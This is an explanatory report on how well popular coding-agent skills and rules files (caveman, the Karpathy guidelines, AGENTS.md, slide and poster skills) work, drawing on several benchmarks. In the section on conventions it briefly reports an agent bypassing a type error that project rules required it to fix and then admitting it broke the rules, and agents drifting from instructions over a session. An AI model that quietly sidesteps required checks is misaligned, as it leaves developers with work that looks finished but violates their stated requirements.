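A third check, Tessl's *juliusbrussee/caveman*, is consistent with the first two. It used 38 scenarios, mostly coding problems, scored against checklists of technical facts. With caveman, all four agents tested scored below their baselines, but only by 0.3 to 1.1 points out of 100. The baselines were already between 94 and 98, so the scenarios were too easy to show how caveman affects harder work.

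All three evaluations graded the finished work, with nobody following along to read the text that caveman removes. On one task the baseline agent wrote 20 passages of explanation and the caveman agent wrote two. Spatie's *Claude Talk Small. Code Still Big* describes liking the short updates for small jobs but going back to normal explanations for complicated ones, because an explanation can expose a wrong assumption before it turns into bad code. If explanations often do this, the skill makes supervised work somewhat less reliable in a way that no automated test would detect.

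### Why people kept it

Users can see the clipped style in every reply, but they can't see the saving, because they don't know how many tokens the agent would have used without the skill. To show them a figure, the project added a counter to Claude Code's status line that displays "lifetime tokens saved", and a command that produces a line for sharing on social media. A session log records only the tokens actually used, so any such total depends on an assumption about usage without the skill. If that assumption comes from chat answers, the counter will show coding users a saving several times too large, and they will share it believing it is accurate.

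Some users estimated the saving accurately without a controlled test. The developer at Spatie put it at 5 to 20% on coding tasks, a range that includes both measured results, and kept the skill anyway because it was funny and quick to read. A star from this developer would be sincere and well informed, but it would not be evidence that the skill saves 65% or makes an agent succeed more often. The README describes readability and speed as the biggest benefits and calls lower cost "a bonus".

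Caveman's advertised saving was exaggerated, since the measured saving was only about an eighth to a fifth as large. A memorable claim and an immediately visible effect carried the skill to 100,000 stars. It makes little or no measurable difference to agents' success, so people weren't choosing a configuration known to make agents less reliable. This fits the appearance hypothesis with a correlation near zero, though a single skill can't settle that.

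Measurement did change the project. By November 2026 its developers had listed JetBrains' 8.5% on the Caveman page, called "be concise" the "real baseline", and explained that they had added tools for shortening what agents read because the speaking style leaves most of an agent's work untouched. The repository's one-line description still advertised a 65% cut. The joke had also become a business. TrustList's *Caveman Code* (2026) describes a desktop app from Caveman Labs, a company backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator.

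## Rules files: the Karpathy guidelines and AGENTS.md

The Karpathy guidelines are a 65-line rules file for how an agent edits code, whereas the caveman skill changes how an agent writes to its user. According to Agentpedia (2026), the guidelines' repository had 226,645 stars on 30 October 2026, more than twice caveman's August count. Under the file's four principles, the agent should state its assumptions and ask when a request is unclear, write the minimum code that solves the problem, change only what the request requires, and define a test of success and work until the code passes it.

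### A famous name on someone else's file

The Karpathy guidelines are based on Andrej Karpathy's complaints about coding agents, but another developer wrote them. On 26 January 2026, Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, posted observations from several weeks of programming with agents. He complained that models build on wrong assumptions without checking them, don't ask for clarification, and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. The next day, a developer with the username forrestchang turned these complaints into instructions and published them in a repository called andrej-karpathy-skills. Neither Karpathy nor Anthropic has endorsed it, Agentpedia notes, and the repository contains no test results.

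Most of the stars came months later. Quimby, in *Karpathy's CLAUDE.md Template*, reports 5,828 new stars on 13 April alone, eleven weeks after the file appeared. Star History's *forrestchang/andrej-karpathy-skills* (2026) shows a total of 88,800 on 27 April, and the count passed 100,000 within two weeks.

MCP Directory's *Karpathy's CLAUDE.md, Annotated (2026)* (2026) concludes that the name "did most of the work", because everyone who searched for Karpathy's advice on Claude Code landed in the same place. That is plausible but untested, since nobody has released the same text under an unknown name. Articles about the file strengthened its association with Karpathy. Quimby and MCP Directory both call it Karpathy's in the title and explain further down that someone else wrote it.

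Karpathy had used agents heavily and described their faults in detail, so Karpathy's name is some reason to trust the diagnosis. But according to Agentpedia, Karpathy's post also mentioned that a few simple attempts to fix these faults through instructions in CLAUDE.md had not solved the problem. Many people may therefore have taken Karpathy's name as a recommendation for a kind of remedy that Karpathy had tried without success.

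A star also doesn't show that anyone installed the file. The skills.sh listing for *andrej-karpathy-skills* showed 935 installs in May 2026, fewer than one for every hundred stars. The README also offers a plugin and a command that downloads the file directly, and skills.sh counts neither. The true number of users must therefore be higher, but no public figure shows by how much.

### Did the four principles help?

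The most widely read evidence for the guidelines is weak. In *Karpathy's 4 CLAUDE.md rules cut Claude mistakes from 41% to 11%*, Mnilax (2026) reported results from 50 tasks across 30 codebases, and added that eight more rules, written by Mnilax, cut the rate to 3%. The article had 3.9 million views within about a week. It counts a mistake whenever a task needed correcting or rewriting to match the user's intention. That is a subjective judgment, and Mnilax apparently made it. Mnilax released no data. The article also estimates that the four principles deal with about 40% of failure modes, which fits a fall from 41% to about 25% better than a fall to 11%. Tessl's skill registry page, *andrej-karpathy-skills*, gives the guidelines a success score 1.14 times the baseline, but from only three scenarios.

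Augment Code, which sells a coding agent called Auggie, ran a much larger test in April 2026, described in *Karpathy skills on OpenClaw* (Zhenylenko, 2026). The company chose 40 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from OpenClaw and had Auggie, Claude Code and Codex produce their own versions. Auggie and Claude Code ran Opus 4.7, and Codex ran GPT-5.4. In the baseline condition, the agents had OpenClaw's existing AGENTS.md, which is about 18,000 characters long. In the other condition, Augment added about 2,500 characters of Karpathy-style rules at the top of that file. Each agent attempted all 40 pull requests six times per condition, and a model judge scored the results from −1 to 1.

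With the rules, overall quality did not change for Auggie or Codex (0.00 each) and fell by 0.07 for Claude Code. Costs fell by 3% for Auggie, 10% for Claude Code and 8% for Codex, mostly because the agents searched and read fewer files. The rules made work cheaper and faster on 30 of the 40 pull requests, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Of the five aspects of the work that the judge scored separately, only the score for unrequested documentation improved for all three agents, by 0.05 or 0.06, so the agents did follow the instruction to add nothing extra.

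This restraint may have made Claude Code's work worse. With the rules, it edited about 5% fewer files per task, and its scores for correctness and completeness fell by 0.07 and 0.06. Zhenylenko compares the drop in quality to replacing Opus with Sonnet, a cheaper model. The article gives no margin of error for the drop and doesn't report checking the judge against human reviewers. Augment also has a commercial interest in a competitor's agent doing worst, although the scores of Codex, another competitor, didn't fall.

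The result may not apply to other projects. Augment found no significant difference on a second project, whose instructions already resembled the Karpathy rules. An automated test also can't fully test the first principle, because nobody answers the agent's questions.

The last line of the guidelines file lists three signs that the guidelines are working: fewer unnecessary changes, fewer rewrites and earlier questions. Augment's results support the first. Someone who reviews an agent's work will notice when it contains less unrequested material, and can reasonably recommend the file for that reason. The guidelines also bring a small saving, which users probably don't notice. There is no good evidence that they make agents succeed more often, and they may have made one agent succeed less often.

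### A file in 60,000 projects

AGENTS.md, by contrast, spread because the companies that make coding agents encourage the use of rules files like it. More than 60,000 public repositories contain a file of this type. Anthropic's documentation tells users to run /init, which has Claude examine the project and write a first CLAUDE.md, and then to add instructions that Claude wouldn't discover by itself. Other agents offer similar commands.

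*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, first released in February 2026) tested this advice and is the most thorough study of rules files so far. It compared three conditions: no rules file, a file generated with the agent's recommended command, and the file the project's developers had written. Each of four agent-model combinations ran once per task in each condition.

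Some of the tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 problems from 11 popular Python projects. None of those projects had a developer-written rules file, so the researchers could test only machine-written ones on these tasks. To test developers' own files, they built a second benchmark from 12 lesser-known projects that had them, narrowing 5,694 pull requests to 138 tasks. Since many of the pull requests were vague or had no tests, an agent wrote a precise description and hidden tests for each task. Every new test had to fail on the old code and pass on the developers' solution. The researchers then reviewed all the tests by hand and, for 25 tasks, loosened tests that required too specific a solution.

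On SWE-bench Lite, machine-written files lowered the average pass rate by about 0.5 percentage points. These are the pass rates that Gloaguen and colleagues report for the 138 new tasks, with averages added:

| Agent and model | No file | Machine-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
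| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Machine-written files lowered scores by about two points here, and neither loss is statistically significant. Developer-written files raised scores by 2.4 points, but if they had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 21% of the time (p = 0.21). Most of the gain comes from the weakest model, Qwen3, which improved by almost eight points. The other three gained only half a point on average, and Claude Code did worse with the developers' file than with none. Developer-written files significantly outperformed machine-written ones (p = 0.038), so a team that wants a rules file should write its own.

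Developers' files may still be useful despite these results. A gain of 2.4 points with a p-value of 0.21 implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six, and many teams would welcome six points. The benchmark may also understate the benefit, because its task descriptions are more precise than most people's requests and leave less for a rules file to add. When the researchers rewrote the SWE-bench descriptions in the same way, pass rates without a file rose by about 15 points. With the rewritten descriptions, machine-written files lowered the pass rate by four points for GPT-5.2 and two for Qwen3. With the original descriptions, they lowered it by two points for GPT-5.2 and raised it by two for Qwen3. This pattern is consistent with files helping less when descriptions are more precise, but the differences are small enough to be noise.

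The effect on cost was much clearer. Machine-written files raised the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, while developer-written files raised it by no more than 19% on average.

### More work for the same result

The files made no difference even though the agents followed them. In the run records that Gloaguen and colleagues examined, agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the rules file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one project, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05.

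Agents did more work when they followed a rules file. They ran more tests, searched and read more files, and usually reasoned for longer. With a machine-written file, GPT-5.2 used 22% more reasoning tokens on SWE-bench Lite. Much of the extra work was evidently not needed to solve the tasks. Deleting the testing section from the machine-written files cut GPT-5.2's cost by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in its pass rate.

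The files were also supposed to help agents find the relevant code with less work. Eight of the 12 developer-written files, and nearly all of those written by three of the four models, included an overview of the project. The researchers counted the steps an agent took before it first opened or edited a file that the real solution had changed, and the overviews did not meaningfully reduce that number. GPT-5.1 mini needed more steps because it searched for the rules file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the file's contents were already in the prompt.

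The researchers suspected that the overviews repeated what agents could read elsewhere in the project. When they tested this by deleting all other documentation, machine-written rules files raised the pass rate by an average of 2.7 points across the three agent-model pairs tested, and did better than the developers' own files. This could explain some of the favorable reports. Many small projects have hardly any documentation, so their developers may see a real improvement from a file that would be redundant in a well-documented project.

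An agent that runs more tests and reads more widely looks diligent to someone watching it. A user who judged the rules file by how thorough the agent seemed would keep the file, even though it raises costs by about a fifth and leaves the number of solved tasks roughly the same.

### Other tests, and a saving that disappeared

A smaller study reached a similar result with newer models. In July 2026, Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, running each task three times under each of three conditions. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a rules file and 55.6% with the full AGENTS.md in its prompt. Codex passed 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. In the third condition, the agents could look up project documentation as needed, and Claude Code passed 55.6% of its runs and Codex 52.9%.

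Khatri examined the runs that came closest to passing and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than information. One task, for example, required a program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. No ordinary project guide would have prevented that mistake. Khatri then reran two such tasks in all three conditions, and the rules file never turned a consistent failure into a success. On the login task, Claude Code succeeded in two of three runs without the file, one of three with it, and none with the documentation.

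The study was large enough to detect only a very large effect. By Khatri's own calculation, it would have missed a true difference of 30 points more than 40% of the time, and detecting a difference of 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks. Running each task more times would help little, because on most tasks the agents either passed every time or failed every time.

One of Khatri's observations helps explain why studies disagree about cost. The rules file for the opshin project includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the time per attempt fell by 23%. This covers only five tasks and could be chance, but it is consistent with Gloaguen and colleagues' results. Agents tend to follow the file's instructions, so they do more work if it includes an instruction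 to run tests and less if it includes a warning that the tests are slow. Khatri also cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files reduced both running time and output tokens for Codex. Khatri suggests that the findings might conflict because the studies tested different companies' agents, but Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, and its costs went up.

Token savings are easy to find by chance. *I Tried to Prove Agent-Readiness Saves Tokens. 52 Runs Later, I Can't*, from wshoffner.dev, tested whether a better grade from its author's tool, which rates projects on how easily agents can understand them, was worth anything. Claude Code answered questions about two copies of one project that differed only in an added AGENTS.md and two other documents. On a difficult question, with five runs per copy, the agent took in 42% fewer new tokens when it had the documents.

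The author withdrew that result after pooling all ten runs of the same question without the documents. Those runs ranged from 2,554 to 15,417 tokens, and the average with the documents fell well inside that range. Most of the variation came from whether the agent read one 713-line file in full or only a few lines of it. All 52 runs gave the right answer, so the experiment could not show any effect on success. One practical problem was that the agent opened AGENTS.md with a command that displayed only the first 60 of its 142 lines, and the most relevant part came later.

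### Conventions that tests don't score

The best defense of rules files is that pass rates don't measure what the files are mainly for. Anthropic's documentation recommends them for coding standards, common workflows, security policies and personal preferences. Hidden tests check whether a program works, but not whether it follows the team's naming scheme or uses the same tools as the rest of the project, and a team may reject working code that does neither. A rules file that got the model to follow such conventions would be valuable even if it didn't change the pass rate.

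The evidence partly supports this reply. The figures for uv show that a single mention in a rules file can change an agent's choice of tool almost completely, and Gloaguen and colleagues themselves recommend the files for unusual practices that an agent could not infer. An agent can even score lower on a fixed test because it obeyed its rules file. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a rules file with one requirement that the hidden tests did not score. Codex followed it and fell from 99.0% to 67.7% on those tests, while the other three agents' scores barely changed.

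However, agents don't follow every preference. In techtrenches.dev's *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract*, a developer describes how Claude Opus 4.6 bypassed a type error that the project's rules required it to fix properly. When asked why, it quoted the rules and admitted breaking them. That is one anecdote, but *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites experiments by McMillan in which agents followed instructions less and less as a session went on, while the file's format and length made little difference.

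Developers may also overestimate how much their rules do. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a survey in which 78% of developers said they had changed their rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding a prohibition. Suppose an agent fails at a task 20% of the time, at random. A developer sees it fail and adds a rule that has no effect. The next attempt has an 80% chance of success anyway, so the rule will usually seem to have worked, and the developer will keep it and perhaps recommend it to others.

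*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* also cites an experiment in which randomly sampled rules performed about as well as rules people had selected, which suggests that careful selection matters less than one would expect. The only rules that improved performance on their own were explicit prohibitions. By MCP Directory's count, roughly half of the rules in the Karpathy guidelines are prohibitions, which is slight evidence in their favor. But if random selection works as well as careful selection, popularity is of little help in choosing rules, even if it perfectly reflects what experienced users prefer.

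The argument from conventions is also a weak reason to adopt a popular file. The rules most likely to be worth having are facts about one project, such as which package tool it uses or that its full test run takes 20 minutes. These facts are useless or wrong elsewhere, so people outside the project have no reason to star a file full of them. A file that 200,000 people can use has to omit them and can offer only general advice to be careful and keep things simple.

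## Popular skills for slides, posters, websites and reports: better looks, little change in content

A rules file for 200,000 people can offer only general advice, but a skill can also include material useful in almost any project, such as slide layouts, icons and chart templates. In *OpenSkillEval*, Ying, Ai and colleagues (2026) tested 30 skills for making presentations, posters, websites, charts and reports. They collected skills from ClawHub, skills.sh and two other marketplaces. Because community skills vary so much in quality and testing is expensive, they used downloads as a rough filter and kept skills with relatively high counts.

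The study included only popular skills, so the results show whether a widely downloaded skill is better than none, but not whether it is better than an obscure one.

Most of the 677 tasks are based on real material. For a presentation, a language model read a web page or document, such as an industry report or an academic paper, and wrote a request for slides about it, with a goal for each slide. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, attempted the tasks in four scaffolds, either without a skill or with an instruction to use a particular one. The tasks have no single right answer, so Claude Opus 4.6 scored most aspects of the output from 1 to 5, usually from screenshots. For a few measures, an agent checked the work directly, for example by recalculating a report's figures from the data.

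### Six skills for slides

In the table below, design covers color, layout and typography. Content is the average of the ratings for completeness (whether the slides include everything the task required) and fidelity (whether they agree with the source).

| Skill | Overall | Design | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ppt-master | 4.27 | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| anthropics-pptx | 4.20 | 3.65 | 4.46 |
| minimax-pptx | 4.09 | 3.47 | 4.40 |
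| No skill | 4.04 | 3.20 | 4.54 |
| powerpoint-pptx | 4.03 | 3.25 | 4.47 |
| pptx-manipulation | 4.02 | 3.29 | 4.43 |
| frontend-slides | 3.96 | 3.52 | 4.24 |

All six skills raised design scores but lowered content scores. Three raised the overall score, but minimax-pptx raised it by only 0.05 points, and powerpoint-pptx and pptx-manipulation scored almost the same as the baseline.

The overall score also includes a rating of how clearly each slide delivers its message. If the four ratings count equally, as they do in the study's comparison of models, the clarity rating would have risen by about 0.45 points with ppt-master and 0.35 with anthropics-pptx. So these two skills seem to have made slides clearer as well as more attractive, but with slightly more omissions or errors.

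Ying and colleagues report no significance tests, and the content losses are small, between 0.07 and 0.30 points. The six losses are also not independent evidence, because all six comparisons use the same baseline. If no skill had any effect, the baseline would still have the highest content score of the seven conditions about one time in seven. However, the baseline also had the highest content score for posters, ahead of four skills, and the best results on functional checks of websites, ahead of eight. It would come first in all three categories by chance only about once in 315 times (7 × 5 × 9). This calculation assumes that all the averages are equally noisy, but it suggests that the skills really did make content slightly worse. The contrast with design is partly due to the scale, since a content score of 4.54 leaves much less room for improvement than a design score of 3.20.

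Better design doesn't seem to have caused the content losses. ppt-master gained 0.71 points in design and lost 0.12 in content, while pptx-manipulation lost almost as much content (0.11) for a design gain of only 0.09. Across the six skills, design and content scores correlate at about −0.1. Six skills are too few to estimate a correlation well, but a value this close to zero would weaken popularity as a signal without reversing it.

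### Templates, density limits and frontend-slides

Skills with more ready-made material improved design more. Ying and colleagues rated each skill's material from 0 to 5 by counting templates, reference documents and lines of design guidance. ppt-master, which contains 101 layouts, 33 chart templates and 640 icons, received a 5 and had the best design score. anthropics-pptx came next on both measures, followed by the two skills rated 2 and then the two rated 1. An agent with a good template doesn't have to invent a layout, which helps weaker models in particular. With ppt-master, Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score for slides rose from about 3.7 to 4.3, close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved without a skill.

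Ying and colleagues suggest that content is lost because a skill's instructions give the agent more to take in while it plans the slides, and because some skills impose layouts that leave too little room for the material. They did not test the two explanations separately, but the second fits frontend-slides, which lost the most content. A copy of its instructions from April 2026, *frontend slides*, limits an ordinary slide to a heading with four to six bullet points or two paragraphs. The agent must split or cut anything that doesn't fit, and can only cut if the task also fixes the number of slides.

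Some users would want text cut from their slides. Penn State's *Cut Clutter* recommends about seven lines and one main idea per slide, with the full detail in notes or a handout. The study's completeness rating works against that advice. The judge is instructed to give full credit for required text even if it overlaps or is hard to read, because the design rating covers legibility, so an agent can cram everything onto a slide without losing points for completeness. The overall score also gives completeness and fidelity together twice the weight of design. If it counted only design and content, weighted equally, frontend-slides would tie with the baseline.

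frontend-slides was also at a disadvantage because it builds presentations as web pages, while the study accepted only PowerPoint files. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) found that slides written in HTML, the language of web pages, looked markedly better than slides generated with Python code, so the skill might have earned a higher design score in its own format. The skill's instructions have also changed. In a later copy, Moltchat Agent Commons' *frontend slides*, they tell the agent to ask whether people will read the slides or watch a talk, and they allow up to eight bullet points on slides for reading. This should reduce omissions, though no known test has measured the effect.

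Even with these reservations, star counts would have been little help in choosing between the best and worst skills in the table. In mid-2026, skills.sh listed 26,700 stars for one (*frontend-slides*, 2026), and ecosyste.ms listed 23,331 for the other (*PPT Master*). A user of either would see the improved layout immediately, but would have to compare the slides with the source to discover that a figure was missing, which is much of the work they had hoped to avoid.

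### Posters and websites

Only one of the four poster skills, visualize, beat the baseline's overall score of 3.95. It scored 4.05 because its design score was higher, at 3.93 against the baseline's 3.56. canvas-design scored 3.91 overall, antv-infographic 3.77 and paper-poster 3.67.

Paper-poster may have failed partly because it produces posters with LaTeX, a typesetting system used mainly for scientific documents, while the tasks included product promotions and event advertisements. It also makes the agent compile the poster, check it against a list of rules and revise it, which often added more than ten steps to the Claude models' runs. In extreme cases the agent produced over four times as many output tokens as it did without the skill, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly ten times as many. The posters had the lowest average score in the test, even though anyone watching would have seen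 the agent check its work carefully.

A user who makes one poster also can't see how similar the skill's posters are to each other. Ying and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct styles a set of images contains. All four poster skills lowered the score, visualize by 2.75 and paper-poster by 3.07. Even the four skills' posters combined were hardly more varied than posters made without a skill. A poster that looks striking to the first person who installs visualize may therefore look familiar once thousands of others have installed it. Among slide skills, frontend-slides also reduced variety, but minimax-pptx increased it.

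For websites, the skills made almost no difference. The baseline scored 4.65 overall, and the scores with the eight skills ranged from 4.54 to 4.67. Four improved design, by at most 0.09 points. One of the others, seo-local-business, mainly concerns search engines, so there was little reason to expect it to improve a site's appearance.

The functional checks of websites depend less on taste. An agent followed the links, operated controls such as expanding menus and looked for the data the task required. The baseline's score, converted back from the five-point scale, is a pass rate of 97.8%. The rate was between 97.0% and 97.5% for six of the skills, 96% for SuperDesign and 95% for frontend-design-ultimate, whose sites failed more than twice as many checks as sites built without a skill. The difference is still small enough that a user who clicked through one or two sites would probably miss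 it.

### Charts and reports

On charts and reports, the skills raised the overall score by less than 0.04 points on average. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the content of the skills, most of which explain how to use a tool but offer little guidance on analyzing data, where the agents were weak. The agents usually plotted the data correctly, but often failed to show clearly the relationship the chart was meant to convey. In their reports, they made claims without significance tests or other checks.

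All ten models also scored higher on their reports' visual quality than on the writing and depth of analysis. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 3.99 for visual quality and 2.82 for writing and analysis. The two ratings use different criteria, so the size of the gap means little, but a reader who judged such a report by its charts would probably overrate it.

Kimi K2.6 was an exception, doing better with several of these skills than without one. Ying and colleagues attribute this partly to the model getting stuck in loops more often without a skill, and they don't regard it as a large benefit of the skills themselves. Still, fewer runs that loop until they time out would make the model more reliable for users, even if the skill contributes nothing to the analysis.

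### What an installed skill does and costs

The scores above come from runs in which the task instructions told the agent to use the skill. In an earlier trial on a sample of 100 tasks per agent, Ying and colleagues placed the skills where the agents could find them, as an ordinary installation does. The agents opened the skill's instructions in only about 48% of cases on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 20%. Explicitly telling the agents to use the skill raised the average to 94%, but they still skipped some of the skill's steps and contradicted others.

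Many users therefore get less from a popular skill than its scores suggest. If an agent opened ppt-master for a random half of its presentations, the average overall gain would be about 0.11 points instead of 0.23. A user who doesn't check which runs used the skill may credit it for all the good ones.

However, the choice of when to read a skill may not be random. Even when told to use the skill, Claude Opus 4.6 opened it in over 95% of presentation tasks but in fewer than half of the chart and report tasks, where skills helped least. Ying and colleagues interpret this as a sensible choice by the model, but it also means that the small effect on charts and reports comes partly from runs in which the agent never read the skill.

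Runs with a skill generally used three to five times as many tokens as runs without one. The bill would usually rise by less, because the token count includes cached input, which is cheaper. Runs that used more tokens often scored better, and the study had no baseline with the same token limit, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tokens.

### How far to trust the judge

Claude Opus 4.6 judged the work, helped write the tasks and was one of the models tested. This is a bigger problem for the ranking of models than for the effect of a skill, since the same model does the work with and without the skill. But if the judge scores polish too highly, the measured design gains will be too large.

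Ying and colleagues had four language researchers review the judge's scores on 100 tasks. On a scale from 1 (unreasonable) to 3, the reviewers gave an average rating of 2.86, and about 6% of their ratings were 1. However, they saw the judge's score and reasons before deciding, which makes agreement more likely than if they had scored the work themselves. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave scores that correlated with the first judge's at 0.855 on 200 cases, but two models can share the same preferences.

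Independent comparisons with people can be much less favorable to model judges. In *PresentBench* (2026), human annotators and a model each ranked five slide decks by overall quality. The model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.258 with the human ones, while the human rankings had a correlation of 0.664 with each other. Detailed scoring criteria brought automatic scores closer to human preferences, and Ying and colleagues' judge used such criteria, so 0.258 probably understates that judge's accuracy. Still, most of the content losses were about a tenth of a point, and a judge that reliably tells good slides from bad ones may not be that precise. Pass-or-fail tasks, such as those Cheng and colleagues used to test published skills, avoid this problem but can't measure design.

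### Audits that found larger gains

*SkillAudit* (2026) reports much better results for popular skills. It tested 226 top-ranked skills from 23 occupational categories, with three tasks for each. A model judge checked every result against a list of requirements. With GPT-5.4 in Codex, the share of requirements met rose from 76.3% without the skill to 94.6% with it. In the arts, design and media category, it rose from 73.6% to 97.6%.

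Much of the difference from Ying and colleagues' results probably comes from the choice of tasks. *SkillAudit* generated each task from the skill's description and aimed it at things the skill provides and the model lacks. The agent saw only the general goal, while the judge had requirements based on an analysis of the skill. An agent without the skill could therefore lose points for leaving out something it had no reason to include. Ying and colleagues took their tasks from outside material and tested every skill in a category on the same kind of request, whether or not the skill suited it.

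*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) also took its tasks from the skills' content, with 1,000 tasks for 500 skills. It found that models differed widely in how closely they followed a skill's instructions and, as a result, in how much they gained from it.

In *SkillAudit*, agents with stronger baselines, measured without skills, generally gained less from using them. Average gains ranged from 13.0 to 24.8 percentage points across six combinations of agent and model, and the agent with the weakest baseline gained the most. This is partly because an agent that already meets 80% of the requirements can gain at most 20 points. The pattern still suggests that praise for a skill can become outdated as models improve.

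The two studies' figures for resource use are easier to reconcile. *SkillAudit* found that skills increased GPT-5.4's running time by about 13% and its input tokens by about 24% on average. It excluded cached input, which Ying and colleagues included, so the much larger increase they reported may consist mostly of instructions and reference files that the agent's scaffold resent at every step.

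## Do stars, downloads and relevance pick out the skills that work?

Well-chosen skills can greatly improve an agent's performance on tasks with a fixed pass-or-fail test, where polish doesn't affect the result. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to finance, each with one or more skills and a program that checks the result. They ran every task on 18 pairings of model and scaffold, three times with the skills and three times without. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5% with skills, and all 18 pairings improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The benchmark's first version, from February 2026, showed a similar gain with 86 tasks and seven pairings. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that version's results as 24.3% without skills and 40.6% with them.

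Agents did not get the same benefit from skills they wrote themselves. In the first version, these skills brought no measurable gain. For the revised version, Li and colleagues had one session write a skill without solving the task, then gave only that skill to a fresh agent. On the three pairings tested, pass rates with these skills fell 8 to 12 points below the baseline, while curated skills raised them by 18 to 25 points. The skills' contents explain only part of the drop, because some agents never found the skill written for them, and in some runs the writing session interfered with the work. Still, users have good reason to look for skills written by other people, so it matters how they choose them.

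The gain of 16.6 points comes from favorable conditions. Li and colleagues rated public skills out of 12 for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and took the benchmark's skills from the top quarter. Those skills averaged 10.1, against 6.2 for public skills in general. The researchers also accepted only 87 of 400 proposed tasks, and one reason for rejection was that the skills made no measurable difference. Excluding such tasks makes the average overstate how much a skill helps with an arbitrary piece of work. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which proposes a new test of skills, notes that almost all the evidence for skills comes from settings where someone had already picked the right one.

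### The same skills with other agents

Cheng and colleagues ran the same 87 tasks with three models in each of three scaffolds. The benchmark's skills raised the average pass rate in all nine pairings, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. GPT-5.5 in OpenCode gained the most, passing 24.1% of its runs without skills and 43.7% with them. An OpenCode user who praised the skills would be right, but switching to Codex without skills would have helped almost as much, since the same model passed 42.2% of its runs there.

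On 32 of the 87 tasks (37%), the skills raised the pass rate for some pairings and lowered it for others. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a skill's usefulness depends on whether the agent can carry out and adapt its procedures. The count is weak evidence for this because each pass rate comes from only three runs. If agents solve a task half the time and a skill has no effect, the probability that it would still appear to help at least one of nine pairings and hurt at least one is about 95%. If they solve the task 95% of the time, that probability is about 47%.

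The records of individual runs support the conclusion better. The exam-block-sequencing task allows several methods, but its skills favor integer programming, an exact but demanding way to find the best solution. Without the skills, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex solved the task in all three runs, using a simpler search in one. With them, it ran out of time in all three, and in one it kept debugging the exact method until the end. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills, switching to a simpler method in one run when its solver stopped. In Li and colleagues' own runs, this was one of the two tasks on which skills did the most harm, with an average loss of 7.4 points.

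### Choosing by relevance

To test ordinary marketplace skills, Cheng and colleagues took the 23 tasks that came with a single skill and looked for alternatives on claude-plugins.dev and ClawHub. They kept skills with at least 100 downloads and removed incomplete, non-English and duplicate entries, which left 37,596. For each task, they searched these by keywords and then by similarity of meaning, excluding copies of the benchmark's own skill. Claude Opus 4.6 read the 50 closest matches and ranked the five most relevant. Each figure in the table is a pass rate over 69 runs, except the average of all five skills, which covers 345.

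| Model and scaffold | No skill | Benchmark's skill | Most relevant skill | Average of all five | First choice by supported operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 40.3% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% | 39.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 20.3% |

The most relevant marketplace skill raised the pass rate for two pairings and lowered it for the third. The third pairing passed two fewer runs out of 69, which is too small a drop to establish harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either. On average across the three pairings, the most relevantskill added 4.8 points, about half the gain from the benchmark's own skill.

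Ranking by relevance hardly helped choose among the five. On average, agents passed 32.4% of runs with the top-ranked skill and 32.0% across all five, so a random pick would have done almost as well. All five were among the closest matches in a collection of tens of thousands, so this comparison can't show whether a relevant skill beats an irrelevant one. It does show that a skill on the right topic may still lack what the task needs.

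Cheng and colleagues therefore ranked the same five skills again, this time by what they equip an agent to do. Claude Opus 4.6 divided each task into basic operations and looked for each one in the skill's instructions and files. An operation counted 1 if the skill fully supported it, 0.5 if the agent would have to add some logic of its own, 0 if the skill did not cover it, and −1 if the skill contradicted a requirement of the task. The skill's score is the average over all operations:

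match = (full + 0.5 × partial − conflicting) / all operations

A skill that fully supports four of ten operations, partly supports three and contradicts one scores 0.45.

One task involved cleaning up laboratory results recorded in mixed units. The most relevant skill, medical-unit-converter, could convert values only if the agent already knew their units. The agent also had to work out the units from plausible ranges and remove incomplete records. Another of the five skills, clinical-data-cleaner, covered much of this and came first in the new ranking.

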